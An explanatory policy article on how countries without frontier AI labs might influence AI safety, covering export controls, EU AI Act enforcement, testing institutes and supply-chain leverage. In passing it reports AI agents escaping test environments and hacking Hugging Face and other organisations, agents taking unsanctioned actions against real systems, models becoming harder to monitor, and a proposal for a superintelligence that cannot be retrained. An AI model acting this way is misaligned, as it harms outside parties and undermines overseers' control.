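# How middle powers could influence AI safety: leverage over US labs or models of their own

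## Countries without a frontier lab and the choices before them

Companies in the United States and China train almost all frontier models, the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The risks of these models extend to other countries. An attacker could use one to help break into a power grid anywhere, and a system that resists its operators' attempts to shut it down may be running on any continent. AI safety is the work of preventing such harms. In debates about AI policy, a middle power is an advanced or regionally important economy, other than the US and China, that hosts no frontier lab (a company that trains frontier models). Germany, Japan, India and Canada are typical examples.

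Analysts disagree about how much countries without a frontier lab can do for AI safety. Some want them to use regulation, testing, skilled people, markets or supply chains to change how US labs work. Others want them to build frontier models themselves. Which course looks better depends partly on the country and a good deal on its goals.

### Who counts as a middle power

One common usage of "middle powers" comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes the policy blog *Threading the Needle*. His January 2025 essay *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* applies the term to most advanced economies other than the US and China. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025), published six months later, uses the G20 without those two countries as a shorthand. This shorthand adds Brazil and Russia but leaves out Taiwan, Israel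 and Singapore, all of which the *Roadmap* describes as having something to trade.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers by their position in the AI economy rather than their wealth. A middle power in this sense hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models at the point of creation. But its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers have to demonstrate. The definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The paper also scores the jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and other measures. Scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15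 for France, with no gap between adjacent scores wider than 0.55, so there is no obvious place to draw a line between the advanced economies and the rest.

Each definition suits the question it was written for. Leicht asks what a country could offer Washington, and a rich industrial economy has more to offer. Schwab and colleagues ask who is writing rules.

France and Canada are hard to classify. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers because they reserve "frontier" for models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53. Outside estimates suggest that neither company had crossed it by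 30 July 2026. France can regulate Mistral, but under this definition those rules would not cover any frontier model. The threshold is a convention. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth as many, and one much larger training run could take either country out of the middle-power group.

These states must all govern models from companies over which they have limited power. Schwab and colleagues write that the states "cannot license or tax" these companies, which is too strong if taken literally, since a country can tax a lab's local sales and the EU places duties on foreign developers. But a lab's choices can still cause harm in countries that had no say in them. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The lab decides both, while the images can turn up wherever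 people use the model. A government that regulates only use acts after the lab has made these decisions.

### Three aims that the debate runs together

A middle power might want safer development inside US labs, such as more testing before release or a slower rollout of a model with dangerous abilities. It might want secure access, meaning confidence that its firms and cyber defenders can use the best US models now and will still have them next year. Or it might want a share of the economic gains. A policy can serve one of these aims and damage another. Tight limits on who may use a model with strong hacking skills could make the world safer but would also leave foreign banks without a tool for finding holes in their own systems. Hosting data centres in return for access gives the labs more computing power but does not by itself make them more careful.

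The word "safety" adds to the confusion, because Leicht's *Roadmap* uses it to mean protection against AI-powered attacks. He lists this among the things middle powers need and expects it to depend on foreign defensive tools, so it is a matter of access. The essay does not discuss how US labs train their models. Leicht made the distinction explicit in January 2026 in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which urged safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) concentrates on the gains from AI, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are the more pressing half of the question for many governments, although their own study covers only risk.

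An earlier list of options had the opposite emphasis. On 15 March 2024 a writer with the pseudonym EffectiveAdvocate, who had worked in the government of a middle power, posted a rough set of ideas during EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2024)*, an event for unfinished posts on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The post is about extreme risk and proposes five paths:

- Research funding. Governments could pay for public goods that no one else supplies, such as collecting data on incidents, monitoring labs from outside, auditing and forecasting.
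- Inputs to AI. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands sit on the supply chain for advanced chips and could restrict who receives them. Talent and data might allow something similar.
- Multilateral institutions. Countries could shape rules and standards through the EU, the UN, the OECD and the AI summits.
- Bilateral relations. A government could nudge Washington or Beijing towards caution at the margin, or offer neutral ground for talks between them.
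- National regulation. Safety conditions on entry to a market might change a lab's behaviour everywhere, or other countries might copy them.

EffectiveAdvocate was unsure how well any of this would work, and noted that wide participation in international bodies could produce proposals too ambitious for the superpowers to accept. In hindsight, the list notably omits building models and the danger of losing access to other people's. By February 2026, the policy institute Chatham House was framing the matter quite differently. Its research paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. All four are chiefly ways for a country to gain control over the AI it uses, rather than to make US labs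 more careful.

### Leicht's roadmap: trade on bottlenecks

The *Roadmap* forecasts that AI capabilities will keep rising quickly over the next decade, with private companies in the US and China, backed by their governments, doing most of the development. In that case, a middle power needs both an economic contribution and strategic leverage.

A country without a frontier lab needs to contribute economically because serving a foreign market costs labs money in legal compliance and product adaptation. If it has no profitable industry that uses AI, labs may stop offering it their full range of products. Buying cheap AI is not enough to secure its economic position either. Leicht compares such a country to the weavers who did well for a while using machine-made yarn, until the power loom arrived. The country also needs leverage because AI may become a security technology. If states guard the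 best models as they guard nuclear secrets, commercial ties will not guarantee access, even for close allies.

Leicht thought middle powers were too far behind in energy, talent and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) to build their own models. Competition for talent and compute was at a record high, and most middle powers had weak economies and little venture capital. Spending has grown since then. Brookings, the Washington think tank, expects five US technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht also didn't want countries to rely on freely downloadable models. He argued that catching up is easier early in a technical paradigm than late, and that governments may stop companies from releasing the strongest models. Newer systems also do much of their computing when they answer a question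 rather than during training, so even a free model needs expensive hardware.

Leicht's alternative is the bottleneck, a sector that AI progress depends on to have real-world effects. When intelligence becomes cheap, the other inputs to production become the constraint, and their owners gain. A thousand new vaccine designs, for example, are worth little until someone manufactures them. Leicht's candidates include the chip supply chain (the Netherlands and Taiwan), robotics (South Korea and Japan), privileged industrial data (Israel and Singapore) and industrial capacity (Germany and Japan). He warned against betting on office services, because AI could replace them or they could move to the US.

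In the strategic half of the argument, Leicht treats AI as a multiplier of industrial capacity. Leicht gives no formula, but if a country has capacity *K* and AI multiplies it by *m*, its effective output is *m* × *K*. An ally with capacity *A* then adds *m* × *A* to the American side, and that amount grows as the models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that US capacity is 100 and Chinese capacity is 150. The US alone would need a multiplier 1.5 times China's to match its output, but with an ally of capacity 50 it would need only an equal one. In return for the ally's capacity, Leicht expects Washington to extend its protection against AI-powered attack and to guarantee supplies of chips and models.

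In the same example, the ally has more to lose if the deal collapses. If *m* is 4, the American side falls from 600 to 400, a loss of a third, while the ally falls from 200 to 50, a loss of three quarters. As *m* rises, the ally loses a larger share and the American loss stays at a third. Losing a third could still decide a close contest with China, which is the case Leicht has in mind, and the arithmetic fits his advice to negotiate early because the terms will get worse. But it also suggests that an ally can be valuable to the US without being able to insist on terms. AI might also let the US expand its own industry fast enough to need no one else. Leicht replies that comparative advantage has usually survived such shifts, and that no prudent American planner would stake a conflict on a few months' lead in AI.

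He therefore advised governments to buy only enough compute to run essential AI services on their own soil. Each should also pick its bottleneck sector, prepare it for AI within months, borrowing if necessary, and then use it as leverage in negotiations. He thought this would be politically easier than a national AI project because it helps existing industries and leaves a country better off even if AI falls short of expectations.

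The *Roadmap* assumes that a middle power will bargain with one great power, in practice usually the US. In a July 2025 essay, Leicht asks whether it could avoid choosing, which depends on what Washington and Beijing decide they are racing for. If both treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only inside a trusted circle, and a middle power has to pick a patron. It must be hard for that patron to do without, and must also show that it can run hardened data centres, enforce export controls and prevent model theft. If both treat AI more like oil, they will want customers, and any country with a decent source of revenue can buy from either side, much as India has kept up ties with both. The hardest case is one in which the US restricts access to its models while China gives away slightly weaker ones. Siding with the US then involves large sacrifices, while siding with China involves few until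 the capabilities the US has withheld turn out to matter for security.

So neutrality is practical mainly in a world of salesmen. Middle powers do not choose which world they get, but Leicht thinks they can influence it slightly, because a superpower that pushes its partners too hard may drive them to its rival. In all three worlds, middle powers depend on chips and models that others control.

### June 2026: the US withdraws two models

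That dependence was tested within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic, a frontier lab in San Francisco, had announced its Mythos model but limited access to selected partners, because the model could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 13 May, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. In early June Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic also released Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities as the new Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, to the public.

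On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the two models. This included transfers to any foreign person anywhere, even those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Brookings notes that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

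The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute. Other US agencies had not reviewed the order, and a Commerce Department official later told Congress that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

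The government relaxed its controls in stages, letting more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to a restricted group, which Anthropic said it was working to expand to international partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in exchange, the company agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

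Allied leaders drew their lesson from the shutdown well before the models came back, at or just before the G7 summit in France, which opened on 15 June, three days after the order. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). He blamed nobody for the shutdown, but said that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody will buy American AI if it may be cut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners"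 access to advanced US models.

The damage was small in one sense, because the interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected two models from one company. But allies were alarmed by how it happened. A letter to the company had removed in one evening access that the EU had spent weeks negotiating, and the order treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian spy. It also harmed safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Chatham House points out that restrictions on foreign access shut out such bodies and reduce the evidence everyone relies on. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts wrote to Washington asking it to reverse the decision. Their letter and the G7 protests may have helped, but Bove's account of the reversal centres on two weeks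 of talks between Anthropic and the administration.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, drew a bleaker conclusion than the politicians did. He argued that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available. In his view, it had hardly thought about allies, let alone tried to pressure them, and they were "mere collateral damage". That is a problem for his own *Roadmap*, since a country can use its factories to bargain for access only if Washington considers what it has to offer. In January 2025 he had told middle powers to stay out of a race they could not win, but he now wanted them to build frontier models together.

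## Regulation, testing and talent as ways to change US labs' safety practices

A country that the US government overlooks may still have some influence over US labs, because they want its customers. Its government can require labs to meet safety conditions before they sell there. If a lab finds it cheaper to meet those conditions everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model, users in other countries get the safer one too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect, after the many EU rules that have spread this way.

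### When a local rule changes a model everywhere

Let *R* be the revenue a lab earns from a market each year, *C* the yearly cost of changing its model for all users, and *V* the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for that market. The lab then has three lawful options:

- It changes the model everywhere if *C* is below both *V* and *R*.
- It makes a separate version if *V* is below both *C* and *R*.
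- Otherwise it leaves the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab earns $4 billion a year in the EU, and a new rule requires extra safety training that would cost $1 billion a year across all users. A second model for Europe would cost $2 billion, so the lab changes the model everywhere, and Americans benefit without any American law. But if its engineers find a $100 million filter for European traffic that satisfies the rule, the lab installs that instead, and Americans don't benefit. The size of the market determines only whether the lab stays, and whether anyone else benefits depends on *C* and *V*.

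*C* should include sales lost elsewhere, which matters a lot for rules that slow a release. In a close race, a lab could lose a lot of sales by holding a model back worldwide for two months, but it loses little by launching two months late only in Europe. Labs are therefore unlikely to follow such a rule worldwide, although a slower rollout is one of the things safety advocates want.

A lab can also break the rule. Leaving aside reputation and repeat fines, the expected cost is about *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size. A 10% chance of a $900 million fine has an expected cost of $90 million, less than even the filter would cost. The Brussels Effect therefore depends on companies expecting the regulator to enforce its rules.

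Researchers disagree about how large *V* is for AI. Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks it is usually small. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, firms rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosure for the rest. Iradukunda (2025) argues the opposite about the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that developers can use to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a signatory would have to customise its models for each market to avoid those measures outside the EU. The cost of doing so makes the Code a global baseline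 for signatories.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and EU requirements could then shape practice everywhere if the EU specifies them early enough. Whether a requirement affects practice outside Europe depends largely on the measure. A lab has to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would want to copy, wherever it stores them, so it can't save money by improving security only in Europe. Tests for dangerous knowledge also examine the one model that everybody uses, although the lab could act on the results only in Europe. Monitoring for misuse is much easier to limit to Europe, since a lab can usually tell roughly where a request comes from.

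In June 2026, a US order about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, which is a small piece of evidence that a rule about some people can affect all users. But an EU rule applies based on where a company offers its model, which is easier to check than nationality.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In his January 2026 essay, Leicht accepts much of this mechanism. He treats European market rules as rules on development in practice, because labs cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for Europe. He calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". His main objection is that when a provision becomes annoying enough, a lab can call on the US administration and its own economic weight to get around it. In the terms used above, the administration's help lowers *p*.

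Leicht also thinks that this kind of regulation works best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on technical provisions, companies build compliance departments around them, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. That may be how the GDPR succeeded. Each later attempt meets resistance sooner, and heads of government are now involved in AI policy. The US administration watches who regulates its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either.

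He doubts that the EU's transparency duties add much to SB 53, the California law that already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He argues that a small gain cannot justify the effort that safety advocates put into the European rules.

The effort also makes safety advocates less credible at home. They are asking their governments to use scarce leverage against the US for a benefit the whole world would share. Some have been unenthusiastic about European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race. Officials then have less reason to listen to them on subjects where their expertise would help, such as defence against AI-enabled attacks. In the US, meanwhile, opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as European. Leicht would rather see the movement's limited money and staff go into resilience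 and national AI strategy.

The point about credibility is hard to check because it rests largely on Leicht's reading of the political mood. The argument about effort also applies less now, since much of the effort behind the AI Act went into writing and passing it and can't be recovered. Advocates now have to decide whether to help enforce an existing law, which takes much less effort.

### What governments have put into law

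Schwab and colleagues address Leicht's argument, describing the sceptical case as "not yet answerable from the published record" because existing trackers list the laws and strategies a country has without showing which duties they impose or on whom. So they read the texts of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and coded each provision separately in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

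Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

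This partly supports Leicht. Most middle powers are not seriously trying to bind US labs, so for now the regulatory route depends almost entirely on the EU. But a shortage of binding rules doesn't show whether such rules would fail. The percentage is also a crude measure of legal force, since it counts a sentence of guidance the same as an EU legal duty. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful than Leicht about legislation, arguing that governments can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

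### The EU's first months of enforcement

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

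Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and the Commission can cut off a company's access to the EU market (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine.

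These powers are strong, but the evaluation unit is small, with 36 people according to Stan. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. It expects the office to respond to complaints rather than check companies systematically.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations,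 and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

Two accidents earlier in the summer gave the AI Office a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing. The AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, according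 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

The Commission may find that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models misbehaved during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. This dispute may matter more for safer development than the size of the fine, because a lab's most capable model is often unreleased,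 and a broad exemption would leave that model largely outside the EU's control.

Leicht's predictions have had mixed results so far. He was right about delays to the AI Act. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the powers over general-purpose models took effect on the date set in the Act.

He seems to have underestimated how much the EU's rules differ from SB 53. The Californian law relies mainly on what companies publish and report, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can ask for unpublished information, test a model itself and take it off the market. For a company with worldwide turnover of $30 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $900 million. The AI Office has already used its power to request information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more than they had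 chosen to disclose, but it has not yet shown that it will use its other powers against them.

Leicht expected public attention to make foreign regulation harder, but once models have broken into real companies, attention can also make it awkward for a regulator to do nothing. A *New York Times* investigation from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found the Commission undecided about tougher regulation because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences, which is the hesitation Leicht described. But after the summer's hacks, Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Several civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Even in the US, voter surveys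 suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November, Uuk reports.

His central prediction, that labs will enlist Washington, remains untested. Donald Trump has resented large EU fines on US technology companies, and his administration opposes international AI rules. But answering a request for information takes a lab little effort, so neither company has had much reason to ask for help. An order to withhold a model, or a fine in the hundreds of millions, would test the prediction. We also don't know whether the Brussels Effect works for frontier safety, since answering questions does not require a lab to change a model anywhere.

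### Influence through expert staff

Another weakness in the EU's position, according to the civil society groups' letter, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. That takes people who understand frontier models about as well as the labs' own staff do. Such people are scarce, and governments that want to build their own models would be competing for them too.

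With enough of these experts, a government can influence labs even without a law. The UK's AI Security Institute does this by testing their models. A lab gives it access to a model, sometimes before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and its researchers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. They tell the lab what they find, so it can fix problems before the public encounters them. The lab gets skilled testing and some outside credibility, and the government learns things about the model that no company would advertise.

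The institute's tests show what a state evaluator can find out, but also that testing carries its own risks. According to Schwab and colleagues, in an account published in July 2026 the institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar behaviour the same month. The institute's count gave a government evidence of the problem that did not come from a company selling AI. The cases also occurred during testing, which the AI Act may not cover because of its research exemption.

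The institute can report such behaviour, but it cannot make a lab retrain a model, delay a launch or provide access to its next model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample likewise lacked the power to act on its findings. An evaluator also misses what happens in tests it does not run, such as the OpenAI evaluation in which the company's models attacked Hugging Face. And the US government can interrupt the arrangement, as the June order showed.

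Voluntary testing may still gain influence over time. Hodes (2026), whose work Schwab and colleagues cite, expects voluntary commitments to develop into shared assessment methods and then into market expectations that work much like regulation. For example, a bank or hospital might refuse to buy a model that no state institute had examined. Until buyers do this, the institute's influence depends on labs continuing to find its help useful.

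One remedy is to combine Britain's testers with the EU's legal powers. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, and a worrying British test result could give the AI Office a reason to demand documents or run its own evaluation. But labs give the British institute access voluntarily, and they might show it less if its findings began to lead to European fines.

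## Supply-chain pressure, access deals and international agreements

The EU has power over US labs because they want its customers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could have power over them as suppliers, because labs train and run their models on chips whose production depends on Dutch, Korean and Japanese companies. Analysts use the term "chokepoint" for a step in the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control. A government that can close a chokepoint might ask for concessions in return for keeping it open, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a halt to the most dangerous research.

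### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Japanese firms supply much of the other chip-making equipment, including the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive material.

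Export bans at these chokepoints would differ in whom they hurt and how quickly. If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, US labs would barely be affected for months, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. The ban would first hurt ASML's main customers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments the Dutch would want as allies. A Korean embargo on memory would hurt the labs sooner, since every new AI processor needs this memory, but the American company Micron also makes it and would gain customers. In both cases, the exporter would start losing sales immediately.

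A threat to withhold supplies works only if the other side believes it, so a country can depend heavily on a supplier and still refuse its demands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing Dutch machines would cost the US $100 billion, while guaranteeing the Dutch access to US models would cost it $5 billion. Suppose also that this access is worth $20 billion to the Netherlands and that an embargo would cost ASML $15 billion in sales. Even if the embargo secured access, the Dutch would gain only $5 billion overall. If Washington threatened retaliation that would cost them slightly more than that, carrying out the embargo would leave them worse off, and the US would have reason to doubt they would do it.

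Washington can also retaliate in areas that have nothing to do with chips. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2026), Leicht mentions tariffs on unrelated goods, intelligence sharing and American support for European security, especially over Ukraine, as leverage Washington might use in response to an allied frontier lab. It could use the same leverage against an embargo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* points out that Canada already has to manage a trade war with the US alongside its dependence on American AI.

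### What ASML has won for the Dutch

The dispute over what ASML may sell to China is the longest test of a chokepoint so far. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker lapse in 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the US to restrict more equipment, and that September the Dutch began to require licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines. A month later the US applied its own rules to even older ASML machines bound for certain Chinese factories. The US could do this because the machines contain American parts, which give it a chokepoint over ASML.

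guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a June 2026 reply to Leicht's *Moonshot*, concludes that ASML gave Europe almost no real leverage in these negotiations and attracted more American pressure. The reason given is that the US can raise the stakes in security, finance and trade all at once. That seems right about the outcome, but the test was a limited one. The Dutch were resisting an American demand, and they did not threaten to withhold machines from the chipmakers that supply US labs. So the record shows that owning a chokepoint did not protect its owner from pressure. It is weaker evidence about what a deliberate threat would achieve.

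guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and bargain together for access to frontier models. The essay borrows a list from Judith Dada, who wrote in *The Economist* after the June shutdown:

- the Netherlands has ASML;
- South Korea has high-bandwidth memory;
- Japan has semiconductor equipment;
- Canada and Norway have energy;
- Germany has industrial data;
- Britain has talent and security expertise.

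Pooling leverage makes refusal more damaging for the US and spreads any retaliation over more countries. It also costs far less than building a frontier lab, and if it fails, the coalition could still build one. guywj accepts that the US might break up the coalition by dealing with members one at a time, but replies that a joint lab would face the same risk and cost much more.

Some of the proposed members have meanwhile moved closer to Washington. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, according to Brookings. The EU joined in late June 2026, within weeks of the order that shut down Anthropic's models, although France had at first opposed joining. In November the US and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins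 Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Members of such schemes could still bargain jointly, but a government that has just agreed to secure a supply chain with the US will find it awkward to threaten to cut it.

### Trading for access

Leicht prefers a compute-for-access deal, which needs no embargo. A country hosts data centres for a lab, and the lab guarantees it the same models that it sells in the US. Labs are short of computing power for inference (running finished models for customers). They also have political reasons to build abroad, since local opposition to data centres is growing in the US and a lab with all its capacity in one country depends on one government. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a deal depends on speed. A big data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and he thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt of capacity in one to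 two years could probably get a deal.

He would rather see governments sign with labs than with the US government, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. His example is the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, in which the American side brought food safety standards into the talks. A lab with a contract has a reason to lobby for its host country. If US officials planned to restrict exports of a model, Anthropic and Nvidia could say that they had gigawatts of capacity abroad and would default on their contracts without an exemption.

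Labs can also withdraw from these deals. OpenAI pulled back from its part of the British plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and has partly withdrawn from a similar project in Norway. By the time of the interview, no data-centre deal included guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission to import the chips, so it lacked the leverage to ask for more.

Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that labs would be powerless if the US government decided to cut off foreigners, as it had just done with Fable 5. Leicht called that episode irrelevant because nobody could use Fable at the time, so foreigners were no worse off than Americans. He wants the deals to insure against US firms having plentiful AI while their foreign competitors do not. He thinks a model that Washington allows on the whole American market can't be too dangerous for allies to have.

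This holds for Fable but not for the more sensitive Mythos 5, which American companies and agencies got back first. Leicht treats such models separately and thinks hosting data centres would help only a little in getting access to them. Countries would also have to meet security standards, probably American ones, covering their companies' defences and their ties to China. This is a serious limitation because the models that Washington restricts most are also the ones foreign cyber defenders most want. A host country that wanted the lab to be more careful could ask for safety testing as well as access, but that would use up some of its bargaining power.

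Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a more confrontational plan in 2026. Its premise is that if US companies are the first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, the US could come to dominate the world economy and outclass every other country militarily. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up by building their own models. It wants them to help the US compete with China and insist on access in return, on equal commercial terms for their companies and comparable terms for their armed forces.

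Besides using data centres, middle powers could adopt American AI so widely that labs would lose heavily by cutting them off, invest in the labs once they go public, and support US foreign policy. But Forethought thinks a country with no alternative can only plead, and China is the only alternative supplier of frontier AI. It therefore argues that middle powers should build a relationship with Beijing and be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the US refuses them access. Later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy US data centres if Washington broke the agreement.

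The second stage of the plan is a fallback in case the US pulls too far ahead. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the US attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that this refusal would be binding only if the US could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently giving up military and political power to an AI. Other countries would then have to verify that the US had done this.

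The China option is least believable for the countries with the most leverage over the chip supply chain. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold much of that chain, but they rely on American protection in a region where China is the main military rival. The Netherlands is further from China but depends on the US through NATO. Carrying out the threat would also help China catch up, which could speed up the race. Forethought acknowledges that a world with several strong powers may bring more competition and a greater risk of war, though it hopes such powers would also press for a slowdown.

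### Trading for a halt to superintelligence

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, would use supply chains for the opposite purpose. They think most middle powers are gambling that a friendly superpower will win the race, control what it builds and then respect their independence. They propose that these countries instead sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the US or China.

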